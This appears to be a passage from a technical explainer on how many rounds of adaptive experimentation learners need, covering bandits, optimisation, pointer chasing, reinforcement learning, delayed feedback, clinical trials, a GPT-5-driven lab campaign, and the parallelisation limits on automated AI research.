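The difference arises because points on a line are ordered. With P queries, the learner cuts an interval into P + 1 pieces and uses the heights at the cuts to determine which piece to search next. In many dimensions, a few heights don't confine the search to a small region.

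### Smooth bowls

High dimension alone doesn't force a learner to use many rounds. Loginov, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Oracle Call Complexity, Rounds and Admissible Noise in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, study smooth convex functions whose curvature always lies between two positive limits. Their learner gets noisy function values but no slopes, which makes the problem "zeroth-order".

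The total number of queries grows like d² under their main smoothness assumption. The number of rounds, however, is at most of order

√κ log(1/ε),

where κ is the largest possible curvature divided by the smallest, and ε is now the error in height. A round bowl has a κ of 1, and a long, narrow valley has a high κ. In each round, the learner estimates the slope at one point by comparing heights along random directions, and then takes a step. Additional dimensions make the slope harder to estimate, which increases the width of each round but not the number of steps.

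Loginov and colleagues also prove that any method with the best possible rate of improvement needs at least on the order of log d rounds, where d is the number of dimensions. For functions whose curvature changes at a limited rate, the minimum is log₂(1 + d/6) rounded up, or two if that is larger. This gives 5 rounds for 100 dimensions, 8 for 1,000 and 18 for a million.

In the proof, the minimum lies inside a series of nested balls. A learner who spreads n queries over a d-dimensional region leaves gaps of about n^(−1/d) times the region's width. With a million queries in 1,000 dimensions, the gaps are still about 99% as wide as the region, so every query in the first round can easily miss a ball. The second round can miss the next ball, which lies inside the first, in the same way. But that ball has to be much smaller, because a smooth function can't change much over a short distance. For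 these functions, each ball's radius is on the order of n^(−1/d) times the square of the previous radius. The accuracy a learner can reach therefore improves very quickly from round to round, and the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of d.

This minimum applies when d is fixed and the number of queries per round grows without limit, so it doesn't give a definite number of rounds for a study of ordinary size. The lower bound depends on d and the upper bound on κ and ε, so a gap remains between them. In experiments with about 1.3 million queries in total, Loginov and colleagues' method reduced the error to within 3.5 times the scale set by the noise after 16 rounds for κ = 10 and 32 rounds for κ = 100.

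### A learner who forgets

In all of these results, the learner can remember everything. *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* returns to a plain list of K arms but lets the learner carry only W bits from one round to the next. The learner loses any data that doesn't fit.

Limiting only memory or only the number of rounds does little harm. A learner that adapts after every trial can get close to minimax regret with order log T bits of memory, because it can compare a few arms at a time and reuse the memory. A learner with unlimited memory can do so in order log log T rounds. A learner under both restrictions needs at least order K/W rounds if T is large enough, even if it can choose the schedule from the data.

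The proof compares how much information the learner needs with how much it can keep in memory. In the hard problem, half of the arms give a reward of 1 in half of their trials, and the others never give a reward. The learner doesn't know which arms are in which half. With 1,000 arms, recording this would take about 995 bits.

To keep its regret low, the learner must rarely try arms that never give a reward. But it can't find one rewarding arm and ignore the others, because its guarantee must also cover problems in which one of those others is slightly better than the rest. Detecting a gap of √(K/T), the hardest gap for K arms, takes about T/K trials, so each rewarding arm must have a reasonable chance of receiving roughly that many. A list of the arms that did receive them is then a rough guide to which arms give rewards, and it contains on the order of K bits of information.

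The learner can base each round only on the W bits it has kept. With M rounds, it carries information forward M − 1 times, so its choices can reflect at most (M − 1)W bits about the arms. That total must be at least of order K, so M must be at least of order K/W.

The constant in the proof is small, so for a million arms and 64 bits of memory, the explicit minimum is only about 30 rounds, although K/W is about 16,000. In this case the theorem also requires a horizon of more than 10^23 trials, even before its constants are included. The paper notes that the proof technique probably makes this requirement stricter than necessary, although some such condition is unavoidable.

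In a matching method, the learner keeps a current champion and compares it with one block of challengers at a time. It records a short summary for each challenger in the block, replaces the champion if a challenger is clearly better, and then erases the summaries to make room for the next block. It goes through the whole list several times, with longer tests on each pass. For 10,000 arms and a billion trials, the method uses 604 rounds if the learner has room for 100 challengers, and 10 if it has room for every challenger.

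Storing a running count and average for every arm takes on the order of K log T bits. The limit doesn't apply to a learner with that much memory, so it doesn't affect a laboratory that keeps all its results. It matters more for systems such as online advertising, which may have too many arms to keep a record of each in fast memory and often update their choices only periodically.

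## What if each experiment depends on what the last one found?

If early results determine which experiments are worth running next, a learner may need as many rounds as the investigation has steps. Extra trials can replace some of these rounds. This takes few extra trials if the learner can test every later step in advance and each step has only a short list of possibilities. Otherwise, the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of steps the learner tries to cover in one round.

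The bandit results don't cover this case because every arm is available from the start. In a ten-step chemical synthesis, by contrast, each reaction uses the product of the one before. A task's *serial depth* is the length of its longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the previous one, so this synthesis has a serial depth of ten.

### Following a chain through shared tables

*Pointer chasing* is the simplest model of such a chain. There are k tables, each with n entries numbered from 0, and every entry contains the number of an entry in the next table. The learner starts at entry 0 of the first table. If that entry contains 417, the learner needs entry 417 of the second table, which gives the entry needed in the third, and so on. The task is to find out whether the last entry on the chain contains 0. A program that follows references through a remote database faces a similar problem,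 since each request takes a round trip to the server.

Huseynzade (2025), in *An Exact Rounds-versus-Queries Trade-off for Pointer Chasing*, calculated the exact price of using fewer rounds. With M rounds, where M is between 1 and k, the smallest number of reads that is always enough is

(k − M)n + M.

Ten tables of 1,000 entries require 10 reads in ten rounds, 1,009 in nine and 9,001 in one. Each round removed adds 999 reads.

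The best method is for the learner to follow the chain one entry at a time for M rounds. In the last round, it also reads every entry in the remaining k − M tables, because it doesn't yet know which of those entries the chain will reach.

To prove that no method needs fewer reads, Huseynzade imagines an opponent who fills in the tables while the learner reads them, without contradicting earlier answers. Putting 0 in every entry off the chain doesn't always force enough reads. With two tables and one round, a learner could read the whole second table, see only zeros and know the answer without reading the first table. That takes n reads, one fewer than the formula gives.

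Huseynzade's opponent instead makes each entry contain its own number, so entry 7 contains 7. Even after reading all of such a table, a learner can't tell where the chain leaves it without knowing where the chain enters. The one exception is the first entry on the chain that the learner hasn't read. When the learner reads it, the opponent makes it point to an unread entry in the next table that still has one.

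The learner can't have requested the new entry in the same round, so it can move the chain forward in this way only once per round. With M rounds, the chain therefore stops in at most M tables, and the learner needs at least one read in each. The chain passes through the other tables without stopping only if the learner has read all n of their entries. If the learner finishes with fewer reads than the formula gives, the chain still has an unread entry, and the answer depends on what that entry contains.

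Huseynzade wrote the theorem and its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A search over all strategies gave the same number of reads in 21 small cases. The theorem covers learners who follow a fixed rule and must always be right. The exact number of reads needed by a learner who chooses at random and may sometimes be wrong is still an open question.

*Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction* (2025) gives evidence that random choices don't remove the penalty. It studies a version in which two people each hold a table, the chain alternates between the tables, and the goal is to exchange as few bits as possible. If each table has a million entries and the chain has ten steps, about 200 bits are enough with ten rounds, but even a randomized method needs on the order of 100,000 bits with nine.

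The penalty shrinks when the chain is long compared with the tables. For a chain of 1,000 steps, ignoring constants, using one round fewer only doubles the number of bits, from about 20,000 to 40,000. Similarly, in Huseynzade's formula, removing one round adds only 10% to the number of reads when there are 10,000 tables of 1,000 entries.

### When every answer leads to different questions

Pointer chasing can be done in parallel with few experiments because every possible chain passes through the same tables. It takes many more experiments if each entry leads to its own separate table. The chain is then a path down a branching tree, and the list of entries that might matter at each step is no longer short.

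Gerbner and Keszegh (2011), in *Path-search in the pyramid and in other graphs*, found the exact number of rounds for this problem when every round has the same width. With b branches at each point, covering i levels in one round takes

1 + b + b² + … + b^(i−1)

questions, and no method can guarantee more progress with fewer. Their proof again uses an opponent, who answers each question with the branch below which the learner has asked the fewest questions in that round. Most of the learner's questions are therefore wasted on branches that the path avoids.

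The table compares the two problems for a chain of ten steps with 1,000 possibilities at each step.

| Rounds | Total reads, shared tables | Total reads, separate tables |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 5,005 | 5,005 |
| 2 | 8,002 | about 2 × 10^12 |
| 1 | 9,001 | about 10^27 |

Covering two steps at a time takes the same amount of work in both problems. The amounts differ when the learner covers more steps at a time, because the number of separate tables grows by a factor of 1,000 at each step.

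A learner who can ask a million questions per round needs exactly 17 rounds to finish a longer chain of 100 steps with ten branches at each. It can cover only six steps per round, because six take 111,111 questions and seven would take 1,111,111. Cutting the rounds to 9 would take 111 billion questions per round. With shared tables of ten entries, the learner could finish the chain in one round with 991 reads.

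Huseynzade gives a general upper limit on the price of merging two rounds. The learner can always ask, in the first round, every question that the second might turn out to need. Suppose the first round has q questions with v possible answers each, and q′ of the questions in the second round depend on the answers. Merging the rounds then adds at most

(v^q − 1)q′

questions. If one question with 1,000 possible answers determines one later question, the limit is 999 extra questions, as in pointer chasing. If two such questions together determine two later ones, the limit is nearly two million. Huseynzade leaves open whether there are problems in which the learner really has to pay this much when q and q′ are larger than 1.

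Some searches fall between the linear and exponential cases. *The Query Complexity of Local Search in Rounds on General Graphs* (2026) considers a network of n points, each with a height, in which the learner wants a point no higher than any of its neighbours. The learner first measures a set of points that cuts the network into pieces. It then moves to a piece next to the lowest point found and cuts that piece up in the same way. With M rounds, this takes at most

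4M(sΔ)^(1−1/M) n^(1/M)

measurements, where Δ is the largest number of neighbours of any point and s measures how many points it takes to cut up the network. For a million points, ignoring constants and the factor sΔ, the total is about 2,000 measurements in two rounds, 300 in three and 60 in six. The first few extra rounds save a great deal, but even one round takes no more than a million measurements because the learner is always searching the same network.

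### When the learner has to reach a stage before testing it

In the problems above, the learner can look at any table or branch whenever it likes. Many experiments don't allow this. For example, a doctor can't study the third stage of a treatment in patients who dropped out after the second.

*Reinforcement learning* covers problems of this kind, in which a learner's actions change the situation it faces next. In the *episodic* version, each trial is an episode of H steps, and every episode starts from the beginning. At each step the system is in one of S states, and the learner picks one of A actions. The action gives a reward and moves the system to a new state, possibly at random. A *policy* specifies which action to take in every state at every step, and regret over T episodes is measured against the best policy. With one state and one step, this is an ordinary bandit.

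Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a learner who wants regret of order √T needs at least on the order of

H/log_A T + log log T

rounds, where the constant in front of √T may be any fixed power of S, A and H. The second term is the bandit limit. The first comes from a chain in which one action at each step keeps the episode on course. Any other action ends progress for the rest of that episode, and only episodes that stay on course to the end of the chain earn rewards.

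Suppose there are ten actions and 100 steps, and the learner uses a million episodes in the first round. It knows nothing yet, so it may as well choose actions at random. About 100,000 episodes have no wrong actions after one step, 10,000 after two and only one after six. The learner therefore finds the right action for roughly the first six steps and learns nothing about the rest. In the second round, it can repeat those six actions in every episode and explore the next six steps.

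With T episodes, a learner can search only about log_A T steps ahead, because each further step divides the number of episodes still on the right path by A. For H = 100, A = 10 and T = 1,000,000, the chain therefore accounts for about 17 rounds and the bandit term for about 4, ignoring constants. With a million times as many episodes, the chain would still require about 8 rounds.

The constants make the proven minimum much smaller. Zhang and colleagues divide the first part of the episode into blocks long enough that even a lucky learner almost never gets through a new one in a single round. In this example, each block has 14 steps instead of six. They also keep at least half of the episode for rewards, so only three blocks fit, and the explicit minimum is two rounds. The figure of 17 describes how far the learner typically gets in this example, while the theorem shows how the required number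 of rounds grows with H.

The chain would be easy if the learner could start an episode on course at any step. It could then try all ten actions at each of the 100 steps in a single round of 1,000 short trials. *From Generative to Episodic* (2025) cites a classic result for general problems with this kind of access. For a fixed number of steps, a learner facing S states and A actions needs to sample each action in each state only about log(SA)/ε² times to find a policy within ε of the best. The total number of samples is roughly proportional to the number of states, actions and steps, and the learner can plan all the samples in advance.

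Without such access, a learner with only one round needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the number of steps. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that, when there are more states than steps, a learner that fixes its data collection in advance needs on the order of A^H/ε² episodes. With ten actions (A) and 100 steps (H), this is at least 10^100.

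The number of rounds a real investigation needs can therefore depend on whether researchers can set up later stages without finishing the earlier ones. A chemist who can buy the intermediate compound for step five can study that step immediately, while one who has to make it must first solve the first four steps. With enough ready-made intermediates, the chemist can use fewer rounds by studying several steps in parallel, and the number of experiments per round grows roughly linearly with the number of steps studied at once.

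### When only the final policy matters

If losses during the trials don't count, one round is enough for a plain list of arms. A chain of steps still requires several rounds, because the learner can't collect data on stages it doesn't reach.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for rounds of N episodes each. In their hard problem, each step has d branches and only one leads onwards. The learner needs more than

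(H − 2)/(2⌈log_d(NH)⌉)

rounds to find a nearly optimal policy reliably. For 100 steps, ten branches and a million episodes per round, this gives at least seven rounds, with all constants included. With fewer, there is a problem on which the learner fails at least 18% of the time.

Width helps only if the learner can try different things within a round. Huang and colleagues also consider a learner that must use one fixed policy throughout each round, as when a hospital adopts one treatment protocol for everyone. This learner can explore only one branch of the hard problem per round, so it needs more than (d − 1)(H − 1)/2 rounds. In the same example, that is at least 446 rounds, even with unlimited patients in each.

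Huang and colleagues show that a learner can still need many rounds when the rules of the system stay the same at every step. What the learner finds early on also applies later, but some states are out of reach at the start. In the video game Breakout, for instance, a player can't learn what to do when most of the bricks are gone without first clearing them. The number of rounds would fall if episodes could start in any state or if every state were only a few steps away.

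### How many rounds are enough?

The known methods explore one step at a time, which takes H rounds. To study step 40, the learner uses what it knows about the first 39 steps to reach as many different situations as possible.

Zhang and colleagues make two such passes. The first shows roughly which situations the learner can reach. The second uses more episodes but avoids policies the first ruled out. The learner then has enough information to compare complete policies, and it eliminates the worse ones in rounds of about T^(1/2), T^(3/4), T^(7/8) episodes and so on. As on the minimax grid, this last stage takes about log log T rounds.

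The total is about 2H + log₂ log₂ T rounds, or 205 when H is 100 steps and T is a million episodes. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes methods that need on the order of H log log T rounds, or about 430 here, ignoring constants. Zhang and colleagues' method needs fewer because it finishes exploring the steps before the log log T stage begins.

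The method's regret is guaranteed to be of order √(SAH³T), up to logarithms, only when the study is very long. For two states, ten actions and 100 steps, another term in the bound is about 10^23, while a learner can lose at most 10^8 in a million episodes. The theorem shows that the number of rounds need not grow faster than H + log log T, but not that 205 rounds would work at this scale.

If only the final policy matters, H rounds are enough. *Near-Optimal Deployment Efficiency in Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Qiao and Wang, 2022) proves this for a learner who explores one step per round using a mixture of policies. The learner needs on the order of d²H⁵/ε² episodes when ε is small, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features that describe the problem. The method doesn't need to know the rewards during exploration, so the learner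 can use the same data to find a good policy for many different goals. However, it assumes that some policy can explore every relevant direction at each step, and finding the right mixture may take an impractical amount of computing time.

For 100 steps and ten branches, the number of rounds needed when only the final policy matters is therefore at least 7 with a million episodes per round, and at most 100 if each round has enough episodes. The methods gain one step per round, while the hard problems allow about log_A T steps per round, so it remains unclear whether a learner could always explore several steps at once.

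### When there are too many possibilities to list

Being able to test any stage in advance isn't enough if the learner can't list everything it might need to test, as when the number of states is very large or infinite. In these problems, researchers describe each combination of state and action by d numbers, called features.

Qiao and Wang assume that the rewards and the chances of reaching each next state both depend linearly on the features. H rounds are then enough, however large d is. Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini (2023), in *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning*, assume only that an action's long-run value is a weighted sum of its features, with d unknown weights that the learner has to work out. Their process continues indefinitely, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, a number below 1.

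Johnson and colleagues prove that a learner needs at least on the order of log log d rounds if its total number of queries is at most a fixed power of d. This bound holds even though the learner may query any state and action in any round and sees the exact result.

The difficulty is that a query doesn't reveal an action's long-run value. It reveals the immediate reward and the next state, which gives the equation

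value here = reward + γ × value there.

Both values depend on the same unknown weights. If the features of the next state, multiplied by γ, match those of the queried action in some direction, the weight in that direction cancels out of the equation. In the hard problem, the next states cancel the weights in many directions at once.

With a polynomial number of queries, the learner can't uncover every direction in the first round, and about d^(1/4) may remain hidden. The learner now knows which ones and can aim its second round at them, but about d^(1/16) may still remain hidden. The exponent shrinks by a factor of four in each round, so the number of rounds needed grows like log log d.

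Zanette had shown that one round isn't enough, but a learner could solve the examples in that proof with two. The new result shows that no fixed number of rounds works for every d, so a learner who can adapt once or twice isn't necessarily much better off than one who can't adapt at all. This is similar to the hidden directions in convex optimisation, although there each round revealed only one direction.

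The growth is very slow. Ignoring constants, with a million features, about 32 directions would remain after one round and two after the second. The theorem applies only when d is large enough, the set of possible actions is infinite, and γ is above 0.87. If the learner has to follow whole policies instead of querying individual states, the bound covers only estimating how good a given policy is, and the question of finding the best policy remains open.

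Johnson and colleagues don't know whether log log d rounds are ever enough. If the features cover every direction, a fully adaptive learner can evaluate a given policy exactly with d queries, one per round, so the number of rounds needed for that task is between log log d and d.

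## How are round counts turned into numbers of cycles and calendar time?

For a plain list of arms, a learner with a million trials needs about four rounds to keep its worst-case regret within twice that of a fully adaptive learner. With a trillion trials, it needs about five. Both estimates ignore constant factors, and the proved minimum is lower. Since the number of rounds changes so little, the calendar time depends mainly on the length of each cycle.

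### From a tolerance to a number of rounds

An estimate starts with four choices:

1. The model and the benchmark. The formula below is for a plain list of arms and minimax regret. If each step of an investigation depends on the one before, the number of steps matters more.
2. The horizon T, which includes everyone who receives the chosen option after the experiments end.
3. The *inflation factor* c that the learner will tolerate. This is regret with M rounds divided by the regret of a learner who adapts after every trial.
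4. The length of a cycle, from the design of one round to the design of the next.

With M rounds, the worst-case regret is of order √K × T^(1/(2−2^(1−M))). A fully adaptive learner's is of order √(KT). Dividing the first by the second gives

inflation factor = T^(1/(2(2^M − 1))).

The number of arms cancels out. To keep the factor at or below c, the learner needs

M ≥ log₂(1 + ln T/(2 ln c)).

| Rounds (M) | T = 10^6 | T = 10^12 | T = 10^24 |
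|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 10^12 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 52 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

For c = 2, the formula gives 3.5, 4.4 and 5.4 when T is 10^6, 10^12 and 10^24, so the learner needs 4, 5 and 6 rounds. Because squaring T adds only one round, a rough estimate of T is enough to plan the number of rounds. An experimenter who expects a million trials and gets a billion still needs four. A stricter tolerance also adds rounds slowly. With a million trials, staying within 10% of the fully adaptive learner takes seven rounds, and staying within 5% takes eight.

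The formula assumes that the gap between two arms could be as large as the standard deviation of a single reward. Experimenters often know that the gap must be smaller. If the largest plausible gap is g standard deviations, the balancing rule behind the minimax grid gives the same formula with T replaced by Tg². For example, if no treatment could be better than another by more than a tenth of a standard deviation, a million trials count as 10,000, and three rounds are enough for c = 2.

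The choice of benchmark can matter more than any of this. To stay within a factor of two of the gap-dependent benchmark, a learner using a geometric grid needs about 20 rounds for a million trials and 40 for a trillion. If the experimenter cares instead about the average loss per trial, a longer horizon requires fewer rounds to reach a given average loss. Ignoring constants and logarithms, two rounds already reduce it to 0.01 for a million trials and 0.0001 for a trillion.

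### The estimate and the proved minimum

The upper and lower bounds on regret are far apart, but the formula treats them as if both had a constant of 1 and no logarithmic factors.

The upper bound for BaSE in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* contains an unspecified constant and a factor of √log(KT), which is 3.8 for two arms and a million trials. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a factor of two with four rounds. For the 50,000 trials in the paper's simulations, the formula gives four rounds and an inflation factor of 1.4. BaSE also needed about four rounds in those simulations, though on problems easier than the worst case.

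The lower bound for two arms and a static grid has a constant of about 0.15. The lower bound for adaptive grids is weaker by a factor of M² and has a much smaller constant. The table shows the fewest rounds each bound allows for regret within a factor of two of √T for two arms, or of √(KT) in general. The last column is hypothetical because it sets the constant in the adaptive bound to 1.

| Trials | Estimate | Proved for two arms and a static grid | Adaptive bound with its constant set to 1 |
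|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 10^12 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 10^24 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

For a trillion trials (T = 10^12) and two rounds, dividing the inflation factor of 100 by M² = 4 gives 25. This is still above 2, so two rounds are too few. For three rounds, dividing the factor of 7.2 by 9 gives 0.8, so the bound doesn't rule out three rounds. These figures leave out the proof's constant of 1/576. With it included, the adaptive bound can't rule out even two rounds until T is about 10^22.

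For a plain list of arms, four rounds for a million trials and five for a trillion are still reasonable planning figures, but nobody has proved that three rounds are too few for either number of trials.

### The last round is the roll-out

The last round is the roll-out, so a learner with M rounds waits for results only M − 1 times before making its final choice. With four rounds and a million trials, the minimax grid leaves about 602,000 trials for the roll-out.

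An experimenter may still follow up the people in the last round, for instance to check for side effects. That adds another wait to the study, but the final choice doesn't depend on it.

### When rounds have a maximum width

A round of 602,000 trials is often impossible. If a round can contain at most B trials, a learner that runs T trials in total needs at least T/B rounds, even if the formula gives fewer. For example, a million trials with at most 100,000 per round require at least ten rounds.

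The learner also needs a few smaller rounds at the start. It could end the first two after 1,000 and 31,600 trials and then run ten rounds of up to 100,000, for a total of twelve. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret from each round is then not much more than 1,000, which is the worst-case regret of a fully adaptive learner. A cap this tight forces so many rounds that the log log term no longer matters.

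The cap may apply only to the experiments. Suppose a laboratory can test 10,000 samples at a time, but the factory that will use the winning design has no such limit. On the four-round grid for a million trials, the first three rounds contain 398,000 trials, so the laboratory has to run at least 40 sets of samples. All the sets within a round follow the same plan, so the laboratory can start the next one as soon as the equipment is free, even if results take six months. The cap then adds running time but no extra six-month waits.

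### From rounds to years

For a study that stops enrolling patients while it waits for results,

total time = time to enrol everyone + M × wait for results.

When each outcome takes six months to observe, the second term alone gives 18 months for three rounds on the minimax grid and 28 years for 56 rounds under UCB2. These are the figures Perchet and colleagues calculated.

Project AWARE, the HIV counselling trial behind this example, enrolled 5,012 patients in about nine months. For that many patients, the formula gives three rounds and an inflation factor of 1.8. The rounds would end after roughly 130, 1,480 and 5,012 patients. Including the nine months of enrolment, the three-round study would take 27 months and the 56-round study almost 29 years.

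The final choice comes much earlier in the three-round study. Enrolling the first 1,480 patients takes less than three months and the two waits together take a year, so the choice comes after about 15 months. AWARE, which enrolled everyone in a single round, also needed about 15 months to get its last outcomes. In the three-round version, the remaining 3,500 patients would all have received whichever option looked better.

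Other fields have very different cycle lengths. Tuynman and Degenne contrast online advertising, where a click can provide feedback almost at once, with clinical trials, where an effect may take months to appear. Perchet and colleagues note that cancer trials often measure survival after one or three years. The table shows the time until the final choice for c = 2, counting M − 1 cycles and excluding any extra time a wider round takes.

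| Cycle length | 10^6 trials (4 rounds) | 10^12 trials (5 rounds) | 10^24 trials (6 rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days |
| One month | 3 months | 4 months | 5 months |
| Three years | 9 years | 12 years | 15 years |

Increasing the number of trials from a million to a trillion adds one cycle, while lengthening each cycle from a day to three years multiplies the time by about 1,100. If researchers could replace three-year survival with a reliable measure taken after one year, a four-round study would reach its final choice six years sooner. Dropping one of the four rounds would save only three years and raise the inflation factor from 1.6 to 2.7.

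An experimenter with a fixed deadline can work backwards to the number of rounds. A ten-year programme with three-year cycles has time for three waits, so it can use four rounds. A five-year programme with the same cycles has time for only one wait and two rounds, which gives an inflation factor of 10 for a million trials. With monthly cycles, both programmes have time for far more rounds than the formula requires.

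### Results that arrive late but continuously

A clinic can keep enrolling patients while it waits for results. If it treats new patients every day and each result arrives six months later, it can change which treatments it assigns daily, but its information is always six months old. This delay is a different constraint from a limit on rounds, and it does much less harm than such a limit when the treatments' average effects are stable.

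Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) proved in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* that delay then adds a separate term to the regret. For each inferior arm, the extra loss is at most its gap times the largest number of its results that are outstanding at once. Their method stores results in a queue for each arm, and an ordinary bandit algorithm takes its results from these queues. When the algorithm selects arm 3, it receives a stored result if there is one. Otherwise, the learner keeps using arm 3 until a result arrives. The algorithm therefore runs as if there were no delay, and the only extra trials are those whose results have not yet reached it.

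In *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues (2025) reduced the extra loss to about the number of outstanding results times the average gap. This matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

Suppose a clinic gives 1,000 patients a month one of two treatments whose success rates differ by 0.1, and outcomes take six months. About 6,000 results are outstanding at any time. The clinic has no results during the first six months, so it can do no better than split those 6,000 patients evenly, which loses 300 successes compared with giving everyone the better treatment. The theorem shows that the total loss from the delay is about this size, whether the clinic treats 100,000 patients or a million.

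A limit on rounds harms the learner more because its longest stretch without new information grows with the horizon. On the four-round minimax grid for a million trials, up to 602,000 results are outstanding at once, and a bound proportional to that number is useless. Continuous enrolment also saves time, because it requires only one wait for results, after the last patient, instead of one per round.

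The delay doesn't have to be constant. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (2021) gives bounds that depend on quantiles of the delay, such as the median, so they hold even if some results never arrive. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026) extends the additive delay term to arms described by shared features. If delays don't depend on the rewards, this term is at most of the order of the largest average delay, however many features there are.

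Delay increases regret more when rewards can change arbitrarily over time, since old results may no longer apply. Joulani and colleagues handle a delay of 1,000 trials by running 1,001 copies of the learner in turn, so that each copy has its last result before it acts again. But each copy learns from only about a thousandth of the trials. For a million trials, the worst-case regret rises from about 1,000 to 31,600, ignoring constants and the number of arms. With stable rewards and two arms, the same delay would add at most about 500.

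Even with stable effects, a trial that continues to enrol while waiting for outcomes may need more patients. Mukherjee and Wason (2025), in *Impact of Endpoint Delay on the Efficiency of Multi Arm Multi Stage Trials*, study trials that compare several treatments with one control and drop treatments at planned interim analyses. Dropping a treatment early normally reduces the number of patients needed. But if the outcome takes longer than a third of the total recruitment period to observe, the trial typically loses more than half of the expected reduction. In AWARE, observing the outcome took two thirds of the recruitment period.

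In one example, a trial of three new treatments and a control needs 200 patients for its first analysis. It enrols about 33 a month, and each outcome takes a year to observe. By the time the first results are complete, the trial has enrolled another 400. Two treatments then need no further testing, and the third needs data from two more stages. Without the delay, the trial would have used 400 patients in total, but it has already enrolled 600.

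Pausing enrolment at each analysis would have kept the number of patients at 400, but the trial would have taken 48 months, with 12 months of enrolment and three one-year waits. The trial that keeps enrolling has all its outcomes after about 30 months, which is 18 months sooner, but it enrols 200 more patients.

### Recent trials and laboratory campaigns

Real studies rarely follow the minimax grid. *Re‐Innovation in Clinical Trial Designs Based on Precision Therapy* reports that the ROSSINI-2 trial held its first two interim analyses when the control group had reached 21% and 45% of its planned size. For three rounds and 10,000 patients, the minimax grid would end the first two rounds after about 2% and 27% of patients. A trial that must reach a reliable conclusion about each treatment has less reason to analyse its data so early. Mukherjee and Wason find that when outcomes are delayed,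 holding analyses earlier than in an evenly spaced schedule can reduce the saving in patients.

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues report the number of rounds in a laboratory campaign and the width of each. GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, designed chemical mixtures to make a protein without living cells at a lower cost per gram, and a largely automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks tested them. Over six months, the six rounds tested 7,502, 1,656, 3,586, 3,211, 4,244 and 7,809 different mixtures. The best mixture made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698.

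These counts add up to 28,008, but the paper gives a total of 29,527, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives more than 36,000. By any of these counts, the rounds had thousands of trials each and took a month on average.

The reaction was meant to run for 20 hours, less than 3% of an average cycle. Between rounds, people changed the stock solutions to make the robots' measurements more accurate, bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested and improved the cell extract. OpenAI reports that after GPT-5 gained access to data-analysis tools, the internet and relevant papers, setting the record took three rounds and two months, or about three weeks per round.

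The campaign doesn't test the log log formula. Only the best mixture mattered, so the laboratory had no reason to keep the first round small. That round contained more than a quarter of the trials, whereas a six-round minimax grid would have given it fewer than 200. The ingredients, the tools and the cell extract also changed along the way, so in later rounds the laboratory wasn't simply choosing from the original list with more data. Without a comparison campaign that used fewer rounds, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the repeated redesigns.

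A field experiment in India used many more rounds with far fewer trials in each. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Kasy and Sautmann compared six ways of recruiting people to an agricultural advice service, with about 10,000 participants in 17 waves, or almost 600 per wave on average. If an option had probability p of being the best, its share of the next wave was proportional to p(1 − p). This limits the leading option to half of the wave and leaves enough participants to test the options closest to it.

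For 10,000 trials and c = 2, the regret formula gives only three rounds. But Kasy and Sautmann wanted to choose the best option at the end rather than minimize regret. They originally claimed, wrongly, that their rule also reduced the expected loss from that choice at the best possible exponential rate. Their correction instead proves a result about the probability, given the data, that the chosen option isn't the best.

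A third round isn't always worth running. *A comparison of clinical development pathways to advance tuberculosis regimen development* describes simulated trials of drug combinations with one interim analysis after 50 patients per arm. This analysis stopped 91.8% of the combinations that the researchers had classed as suboptimal and let 99.8% of the desirable ones continue. The researchers also tried adding a second analysis, which would create a third round, but it could have stopped too few additional suboptimal combinations to justify the extra work.

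## What does the floor imply for the speed of automated AI research?

If AI systems took over AI research, a company could run millions of AI researchers at once, but they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish. For a fixed list of ideas, the floor (the smallest number of rounds that is enough) is only a handful, so the waiting need not slow progress much. If each discovery depends on the one before it, the number of rounds grows with the number of discoveries, and adding researchers removes few of those rounds.

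*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the feedback loop behind much of the debate, in which better AI systems act as a larger and faster research workforce that builds still better systems. The loop's speed depends partly on how much a larger workforce can do in parallel. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) points out that extra money speeds up a project less if researchers must solve its problems in order, or if its physical tests take a long time.

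### Trammell's argument

Two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two teams that write the same paper add no more knowledge than one. This difference is the starting point of *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) by Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. More researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

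Trammell gives the example of trying to double the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes with today's tools, because they would have to find possible improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes in parallel.

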